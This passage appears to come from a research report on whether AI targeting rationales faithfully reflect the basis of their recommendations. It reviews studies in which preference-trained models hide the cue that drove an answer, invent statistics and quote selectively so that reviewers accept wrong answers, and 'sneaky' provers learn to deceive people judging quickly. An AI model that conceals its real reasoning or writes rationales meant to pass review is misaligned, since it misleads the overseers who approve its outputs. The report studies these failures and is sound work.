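Next, Ferreira and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of 16 responses, which changes the output without changing the model. Accuracy on the math task rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the accuracy gain did not depend on the forbidden solution. With the solution removed from the prompt, picking the best of 16 still raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6%, so the advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15. The pronoun task is better evidence, because the profession's effect on how often the model gave the stereotyped answer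 grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

To measure the effect of training, the researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-reward response over the lowest. They then counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue favored, did not mention the cue, and no longer gave that answer when the cue was removed. The table shows the results for single responses, including results for a repair described below.

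| Model | Unfaithful explanations, math task | Unfaithful explanations, pronoun task |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| After training with the 27-billion-parameter reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| The same, with the repair | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| After training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| The same, with the repair | 22.8% | 7.4% |

Only one of the four changes from training is large, and results on the pronoun task improved slightly with the smaller reward model. When the researchers took the majority answer from 16 samples instead, the math figure rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but how much depends on the reward model and the task.

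### Giving the reward model a causal attribution

Ferreira and colleagues' repair gives the reward model the information it lacks. They ran each prompt a second time without the cue. If the model no longer gave the answer the cue favored, they took this as evidence that the cue had caused that answer, and added a sentence to the original response before scoring it: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model could then penalize hidden use of the solution as heavily as admitted use.

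With the repair, selecting the response the reward model scored highest out of 16 closed 41% of the gap between accuracy with and without the solution on the math task, and 71% of the corresponding gap on the pronoun task. A simpler version, which added the sentence whenever the answer changed at all, closed 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response did little, so the benefit came from identifying which responses depended on the cue. Results on a smaller Llama model were similar.

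In these experiments, the repair mostly made the selected answers less dependent on the cue. It did less to produce admissions, which stayed below 3% on the math task when the reward model chose among 16 responses. Reducing dependence is enough if the model should never use the cue. But a database label is often legitimate evidence, and an approver usually needs to know how much it affected the recommendation, rather than have the software ignore it.

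A military developer could apply the repair to a real prohibition, such as a rule against nominating a building based on a single old record. Someone would have to list the prohibited cues in advance and produce a realistic version of each file without them. Ferreira and colleagues describe the need for good altered inputs as a core challenge, especially when the cue is subtle. An old label is easy to delete from its own field, but an analyst's summary based on that label may repeat the claim.

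### A stand-in for commercial reward models

Publicly available reward models may differ from the ones that companies use. James Chua and Owain Evans could not access the companies' models for *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a stand-in. They took questions on which a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, had changed a model's answer. For each question, they sampled up to ten responses to find two that gave the same answer, only one of which described the cue's influence. GPT-4o then rated the two responses separately from 0 to 10 for how well they followed the user's instructions.

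Excluding ties, the unfaithful response got the higher rating in 63% of pairs from Google's Gemini reasoning model and 71% of pairs from Alibaba's Qwen, with DeepSeek-R1 in between. Some prompts included an instruction not to be biased by the cue, which would justify a lower rating for a response in which the model admitted being biased. But the unfaithful response also tended to get the higher rating when the cue was the professor's opinion or black squares next to the answers, and those prompts had no such instruction.

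Chua and Evans suggest two reasons. First, the scorer has no information that the cue changed the answer, so it may treat a truthful admission as an error. Second, people may prefer a simple, confident explanation to one with hesitation and backtracking. Choosing the shorter response in each pair would also have picked the unfaithful one 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. A developer who penalizes long answers to save money or the reader's time could therefore unintentionally select against disclosure.

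This is indirect evidence about training, because the experiment trained no model and so shows an incentive without measuring its effect. GPT-4o followed a one-line prompt about instructions, while a commercial reward model learns from many human choices about overall quality. Chua and Evans cite research in which ratings by models like GPT-4 matched human preferences well, but that does not establish agreement on this kind of comparison. The samples were also small. The paper's breakdown by cue gives figures from 65% to 100%, one with a margin of error of 39 points either way, and for Gemini every figure is higher than the overall 63%. The preference is consistent in direction but uncertain in size.

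### Raters who can check the sources

The argument so far depends on raters seeing little besides the rationale. A rater who can open the target file might notice that the label is eight years old and mark down a rationale that omits this. The reward gap would then change sign, as in the last row of the table of illustrative figures, and training would make such omissions rare. Giving raters access to the file would probably be the most useful change to how they work, because they could also penalize invented intercepts and misread images.

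However, the file contains the evidence but not how much weight the software gave each item. The rater would mark down systems A and B equally for omitting the label, though it decided the outcome only in A, so both would learn to mention it. The approver would be better off with either rationale, since the label's age matters to whether the target is correct, but neither system would have learned to report its own computation. To reward such reporting, the rater would also need the results of reruns with parts of the file removed, which the repair by Ferreira and colleagues roughly provides.

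Checking sources also takes time, and raters under time pressure may instead judge the text by how convincing it is (the next section covers an experiment on this).

### Rewards for correct outcomes only

Developers now train many reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, such as math and code, and reward only the final answer. Two responses with the same answer earn the same reward whether or not they mention a cue, so this training does not directly push models to conceal it. Chua and Evans suggest this may be why reasoning models disclose cues more often. DeepSeek-R1, trained mainly on outcomes, described the influence of the professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the company's non-reasoning model.

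But other differences could explain the result. Reasoning models often write two to five times as much, which gives them more room to mention a cue. DeepSeek also trained an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate R1's written reasoning, without outcome-based training of that kind, and the model's disclosure rate for the same cue rose from near zero to 48%. A model can therefore learn to disclose cues by imitation, though outcome rewards may still have produced the habit in R1.

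A reward for correct answers gives the model no incentive to rely on what it writes, either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models with this kind of reward on 40 kinds of puzzles and measured two properties of their reasoning before and after training.

- For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each point and compared the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. An average difference near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.
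- For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same result.

In the main experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers suspected that the model could do many of the puzzles without reasoning, and confirmed this by training it to answer directly. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training it to reason first.

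Results for models that handle images are no better. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally decreased when such models were fine-tuned to give accurate answers, even when the training data included misleading captions. These models are the closer comparison for a system that works from satellite and drone imagery.

Outcome rewards also require a reliable record of the right answer. A math problem has a known answer, but whether a building was a command post on a given day may remain unknown even after a strike. If a developer used the target database as the answer key, a model would earn rewards for reproducing old labels, including the wrong ones.

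### Training directly on faithfulness

If ordinary rewards don't depend on faithfulness, a developer can add a measure of it to the reward. Yu and colleagues did this by adding either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Each addition generally improved both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. They checked whether the model was getting the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning. Sufficiency still improved under a stricter version of the measure that removed paraphrases of the question.

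Another remedy was to train the model on good examples first. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and had a stronger model write out the reasoning as if teaching a student. After the model was trained on 64 of these examples and then with the usual outcome rewards, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The answer therefore depended more on the written reasoning, but neither measure tests whether the reasoning discloses a planted cue.

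Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded disclosure itself. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert the word "secretly", the answer may change to wanting to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should then mention the secrecy. The reward works like this:

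| | Explanation mentions the inserted word | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The word did not change the answer | 0 | 1 |

The reward for silence about irrelevant words is important, because otherwise the model could score well by mentioning everything. The researchers measured success as the correlation between influence and mention, which is zero for a model that always or never mentions the word. It rose from near zero to 0.54 for a Llama model and 0.40 for a Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters. (The paper reports higher scores for cues about someone's opinion, but it gives identical figures for two different training methods, so one set may be a mistake.)

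The gains carried over to new question sets but hardly at all to new kinds of cue. The Llama model trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on cues about someone's opinion. Training on opinions did not help with inserted words, and the Qwen model showed no transfer between kinds of cue. A targeting system trained to disclose the influence of old labels might therefore still fail to disclose the influence of a commander's known view.

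Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still left the word out. So a model may have the information needed for a faithful rationale but omit it until a developer rewards including it. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that part of the problem is what training rewards, not what the model can report.

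The researchers labeled the influential words before training and did not update the labels as the model changed, so some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting toward the old labels. Explanations also became shorter, particularly when the model classified the inserted word as having no influence. A short rationale that names the decisive input may still leave out context that the approver needs. The study did not measure how convincing people found the new explanations or how the training affected accuracy.

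*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes a related reward that uses two judgments. The first, based only on the final answer, is whether it matches the answer the cue suggested. The second, based only on the reasoning, is whether it cites the cue as a reason and commits to that answer. The model loses reward whenever the two judgments disagree. Because the second judgment ignores the final answer, a correct answer cannot make up for reasoning that omits the cue. However, a model might learn to credit the cue for an answer it would have given anyway, unless the training questions exclude such cases.

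Rewarding faithfulness has not always worked. In *Why2Speak* (2026), it produced no measurable improvement over rewarding accuracy alone or over the untrained model. The model was rewarded when its decision changed after researchers altered its written reasoning. It could earn this reward by depending on the presence of some text in that position, whatever the text said. Results also varied more among three training runs with the same accuracy reward than between the two kinds of reward, so a gain from a single run may be luck.

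This criticism partly applies to Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance, which also disturbs the reasoning by cutting it short. But sufficiency improved at the same time, which partly answers the criticism, because another model could not work out the answer from meaningless filler. The image study had a different problem. When it gave credit only for answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning, training favored easy strategies, such as following a caption that happened to be right.

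Training a model directly for faithfulness is still the strongest exception to the argument that training rewards convincing explanations, because it rewards a property that raters cannot see. But the developer has to choose a measure of faithfulness, and the model learns to satisfy that measure. A buyer should therefore test such a model with kinds of cues that were not in its training.

### What remains unknown about targeting models

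None of these experiments used a model from a targeting system, and most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than current commercial ones. The accounts of Maven cited earlier name Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, but they do not settle how developers trained the versions in military use. To apply the argument with confidence, an outsider would need to know:

- whether those versions had any further preference training for military work
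- whether the raters were officers, contractors or other models
- whether they compared rationales for targets and could open the underlying files
- how strongly the reward favored brevity or confidence
- whether anyone tested faithfulness before and after the training.

A general-purpose model retains the effects of its earlier preference training even if no military raters judge its outputs. If the model only writes up nominations made by other software, that training affects the rationale but not the nomination, so it can make the text more convincing without changing the quality of the targets.

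Developers might be tempted to train a model further on records of which nominations approvers accepted or rejected, since these decisions resemble a rater's choices. It is unknown whether any developer does this. A model trained this way would be rewarded for getting strikes approved, even when the approver relied on an incomplete rationale.

A developer with access to the reward model could check for the problem quite easily. He et al. test what a reward model favors by adding a feature to one response, removing it from another and scoring both again. For a targeting model, the feature would be a sentence admitting that the nomination rests on an old label. If adding it lowers the score and removing it raises the score across many files, the training penalizes the admission. This test is safer than relying on a written account of what the reward model favors. He et al. trained models to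 write such accounts, but only 38% to 48% of the features named in them changed the score as predicted in both directions.

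## Reviewers who accepted more wrong answers after preference training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. Reviewers judged answers that a model wrote before and after the training. The answers written after training were hardly more accurate, but reviewers approved more of them and accepted many more of the wrong ones. The models are now old, and critics have since found serious faults in how the researchers trained them, so the result is best treated as historical.

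### The tasks, the reviewers and the rewards

In the reading task, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an answer and argued for it. Reviewers saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Reviewers had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

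The 35 reviewers for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial, especially those who simply agreed with the model. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering reviewed the programs. None of the reviewers knew which version of the model had written an answer. They were fairly careful, and they had a reason to get it right because correct judgments earned more money ($3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task).

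The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, using three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models.
- For programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

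The third reward imitated what reviewers did, though it looks crude. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts (0.63).

### What changed after training

Approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 points with the general one and 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often reviewers were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong answer. The second measure covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

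| Task and reward | Errors before | Errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, reviewers were less accurate than random guessing. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Laziness does not explain it either, because reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540).

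After preference training, the model's wrong answers passed reviewers' checks more often. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before the training, the model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer. Afterward, it supported the same answer with invented statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy, and a reviewer cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. Another question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story. The reviewer of the earlier version noticed that the quotation did not support the answer, while the reviewer of the later version found the evidence sufficient.

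One programming reviewer was certain a program was correct after it passed all four tests he or she ran, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Incorrect programs from the trained model also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so reviewers gave up reading them and relied on tests that the programs could pass.

Selective quotation is harder to catch than invention because every quoted item is in the source, as the radio traffic and the vehicles are in the command post example.

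In a further test bearing on the cause, the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Correctness improved, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, models trained this way argued unconvincingly, and reviewers often marked themselves as unsure. As a possible remedy, the researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

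### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code and repeated part of the training. In their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

Their main complaint is about the reading task. The reward models had no access to the passage, so they could reward only how good an argument sounded, not whether the answer was right. The model being trained was given the passage cut to about 480 tokens, which was too little to determine the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. Training under these conditions cannot teach a model to answer correctly, only to argue more convincingly.

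Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real raters don't have time to check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper didn't mention this.

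The critique seems right about the main fault, but the critics retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. The critics also ran a version with the newer model and the old, shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, which they take to mean the problem is gone. However, a model that is right half the time could still have become more persuasive when wrong, and only a test with human reviewers could settle that.

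Wen and colleagues' reviewers did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment does not show that well-run preference training would produce a model that misleads them. For targeting, the faulty setup may be more relevant than a well-run one. A language model that writes up nominations made by other software, and whose raters cannot open a classified file, would be in much the same position as the model that saw a tenth of the passage.

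Other studies of preference training are consistent with this finding, but they measured the text rather than readers' mistakes. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, about political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found that accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by an average of 25% in four small models. Most of that drop came from an earlier step, in which the models learned to imitate preferred responses, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the reward itself.

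### A calculation for 1,000 recommendations

A higher acceptance rate for wrong recommendations does more damage when more of the recommendations are wrong to begin with. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are correct. The reviewer approves 720 of the correct ones (90%) and 80 of the 200 wrong ones (40%), so 90% of the 800 approved recommendations are correct.

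Now the rationales for wrong recommendations become more convincing, and the reviewer passes 60% of them. Wrong approvals rise by half, from 80 to 120, but the share of approved recommendations that are correct falls only from 90% to about 86% (720 out of 840). A commander who looks only at throughput would see 840 approvals instead of 800 and might think the software had improved.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one:

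odds after approval = odds before × (share of correct ones passed / share of wrong ones passed)

The odds start at 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Approval multiplies them by 2.25 (0.9 / 0.4) in the first case and by 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6) in the second.

| Wrong ones passed | Wrong approvals | Factor | Chance that an approved one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 97% |
| 40% | 80 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 120 | 1.5 | 86% |
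| 90% | 180 | 1 | 80% |

In the last row, the reviewer approves right and wrong recommendations equally often, so the approved ones are no more likely to be correct than the whole batch. A convincing rationale is evidence for a recommendation only to the extent that wrong recommendations are less likely to get one. If the software can justify striking an ambulance station as convincingly as striking a command post, the reviewer can't tell from the quality of the rationale which one the target is.

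The drop is larger when the software is less accurate. If only half of the 1,000 recommendations were correct, the chance that an approved one is correct would fall from 69% to 60%. Approvers can't calculate these numbers from the files they review, because estimating the share of wrong recommendations that get approved requires a set of recommendations known to be wrong.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

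Like preference training, ordinary explanations often lead people to accept more wrong answers, according to studies that compare people who see only a machine's advice with people who also see reasons for it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging the same of book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw reasons for the answer, given as highlighted phrases or, for the logic questions, as short arguments written by a person.

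People with AI help were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, but showing them the AI's reasons did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights supporting the predicted answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. On book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those items right, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to see and may have taught participants to rely on it less.

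The clearest figures for language models come from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and some saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, whose verdicts were right 78% of the time.

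| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with paragraphs (73%), and people took less than half as long with explanations. Anyone who measured only average accuracy and speed would have chosen explanations. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who were given neither explanations nor paragraphs. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it included quotations. Adding the source paragraphs did not significantly help.

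Readers agreed with 87% of the right explanations and 65% of the wrong ones. Their agreement therefore multiplied the odds that ChatGPT was right by about 1.3, which raised the chance only from 78% to about 83%. People who read the paragraphs without seeing ChatGPT's verdict would have matched it 79% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Their agreement would have raised the chance to about 86%, because they had formed their own view.

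Si and colleagues also showed some people two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the items that the single explanation had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. ChatGPT sometimes wrote a good case for the wrong side. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third in wins among baseball managers. He ranks fifth, but the supporting explanation repeated the claim.

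These exact percentages deserve little weight because each group had only 16 people and the model dates from 2023, but more recent work supports the main finding. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested users who could not verify the answer, which is closer to an approver's position than a quiz with access to Wikipedia. Written reasoning and explanations produced after the answer both increased acceptance, whether or not the answer was correct. Only "dual" explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

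### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Not every study finds this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used LSAT questions, but with explanations written by a language model. People who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, while those who also saw its explanation answered 72.5% correctly. With explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions instead of 62.5%, and recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors instead of 27.5%. These figures imply that the AI alone was right about 60% of the time, so people who saw explanations did better than the AI and people who didn't did worse.

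A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so the reader can immediately test any step in the logic that an explanation points out. This can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question and found no gain from explanations written by a person. Expert explanations also helped less than the model's in the 2026 study, with 55.5% accuracy. How an explanation sets out its steps may matter as much as whether the reader can check them.

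Links to sources also make checking easier. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. But the links help only if people check them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people inspect the evidence behind them.

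Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
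3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

This method differs from ordinary preference training because it includes a sneaky role, which keeps producing convincing wrong solutions that the verifier has to learn to reject. The training therefore acts directly on the share of wrong solutions passed in the calculation above.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the larger model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and strange, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the new method, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same procedure also produces a model that is good at deceiving people who have little time, though this result comes from a pilot study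 with design flaws. In a variant that rewarded the larger model only for convincing the verifier, also tested in a flawed pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly.

The model whose solutions were easier to check solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form. The second model must keep the same answer. Accuracy was 56.9% with the rewriting and 57.0% without it, but the study did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

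They call the second model "faithful" if it keeps the first one's answer. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this arrangement, in which one component decides and another writes the text. That may not matter for checking the answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish between an account of how a model reasoned and a solution that lets someone verify the result, and argue that the verifiable solution matters more when the stakes are high.

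The method needs training problems with known answers and a checker capable of doing the check, and targeting may not meet these requirements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows what can happen without a capable checker. In one pairing of AI models, the verifier accepted 32.1% of false answers unchanged and only 25.0% of true ones, a difference that may be due to chance. Its acceptance was therefore no evidence that an answer was true. In another pairing, the verifier accepted 36.9% of false answers unchanged and 73.5% of true ones, so acceptance about doubled the odds that an answer was true. The first verifier may have done worse because it lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

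### Which of these conditions a target approver shares

Time pressure is the most obvious condition that target approvers may share with Wen and colleagues' reviewers. At the reported pace of about 340 targets a day, spending three minutes on each file would take one person 17 hours. Public accounts do not give the number of people sharing the work or the time they spend on each nomination, so outsiders cannot tell whether approvers have more time than the reviewers did. Like the reviewers, approvers may also have more source material than they can read, and a rationale they can read instead.

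The approver is probably worse off than the participants in these studies in two respects. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each item whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to notice when the AI was unreliable. An approver may learn much later, or never, what was in the building. Most of the answers in Wen and colleagues' study came from a set balanced between right and wrong, so reviewers saw mistakes constantly. An approver whose last fifty nominations all seemed sound has less reason to examine the next one closely.

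Other differences favor the approver, who may know the area, can consult lawyers and analysts, and can refuse to decide until someone supplies better evidence. Crowdworkers paid a few dollars for a correct answer are a poor model of an officer who is accountable for a strike. The experiments with military participants in the next section are a better guide. Wen and colleagues' result does not apply if the reasons that approvers read come from a fixed template filled with database fields rather than from a preference-trained model, although the studies of ordinary explanations still might.

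The biggest difference from targeting may be that reviewers in these tasks have what they need to check an answer. The answer to a reading question is somewhere in the passage, and a reviewer can run a program. A target file may contain nothing that settles whether a building is still a command post. A rationale can make checking faster by giving the date and source of each item, so that the approver sees at once that the building's label is eight years old. But if only a new satellite image can settle the question, the approver has to wait for it, however well written the rationale is.

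## Soldiers judging machine targeting advice in experiments and in Gaza

People judging a machine's advice can show automation bias, following the advice when it is wrong, or algorithm aversion, rejecting it when it is right or trusting it less than the same advice from a person. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) criticizes legal and ethical writers for often assuming, without evidence, that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. It points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when much is at stake.

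Three experiments with military participants mostly support him. But soldiers who worked on Israel's strikes in Gaza have described colleagues approving machine-generated targets with hardly any checks.

### A replica targeting system

The largest experimental study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged proposed strikes in simulated scenarios, using intelligence from either software or human analysts. The main question, set out in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether people would defer more to the software.

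Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. When participants got more detailed information, the gap between human and machine advice narrowed, according to the paper's abstract, or disappeared, according to Shereshevsky's essay. Neither source gives the size of the gap, which could be a few percentage points or a third of all strikes. The size matters for predicting how many machine-nominated targets a headquarters would reject.

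According to the abstract, the narrowing was due to "explainable AI" features. The term usually refers to methods that describe how a model reached its output, but here it seems to mean showing users some of the software's inputs. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reprints the abstract. A reader commenting on the post describes the scenarios in the second experiment as showing "three points of source data" and says participants trusted the software more when they could see its inputs. If that is right, participants saw some of the evidence for a strike, but not how much weight the software gave to each item.

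In the command post example, a display could show three genuine items of evidence and still leave out the old label that decided the nomination. The experiment measured how soldiers respond to seeing evidence, so it did not test whether they respond better to a faithful rationale than to an unfaithful one.

The same reader reports that the extra information appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the narrowing comes from comparing two experiments rather than randomly assigned groups within one, and different participants or scenarios could explain part of it.

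The abstract also reports "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, but the published summaries describe how often participants approved strikes and how certain they were, not how often they were right. Such measures can show whom people trust, but not whether they told good recommendations from bad ones.

Suppose participants approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 70% of those that software recommends (the figures are invented). By the study's measure, this is algorithm aversion. But if half of the software's targets are wrong, and participants approve right and wrong ones equally often, they follow the machine's bad advice 70% of the time, which is severe automation bias under the definition at the start of this section. Extra information might close the gap by raising approval of the software's targets to 80%, but the additional strikes approved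 could be on command posts, ambulance stations or both.

The finding of no automation bias means only that participants did not favor the machine over a person, not that their review would catch mistakes. It is still useful because it contradicts a common prediction about soldiers and comes from a large sample of them.

According to the reader's summary, participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. Those who knew more about technology differed in how certain they were of their decisions.

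### Cadets and a stated test record

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin used a task with known answers, so they could count mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. For comparison, the researchers took 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Each round went as follows:

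1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail.
2. An adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, said whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. A line of text said that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or was still being tested.
3. The participant kept the first answer or switched.

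After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds, five easier and five harder. About one round in nine had no advice. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The first four rows of the table show how often people switched. The other rows cover only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

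| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched to follow wrong advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

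(A separate summary table in the paper puts overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about double the rates above, so the comparison between groups is safer to use than the absolute figures.)

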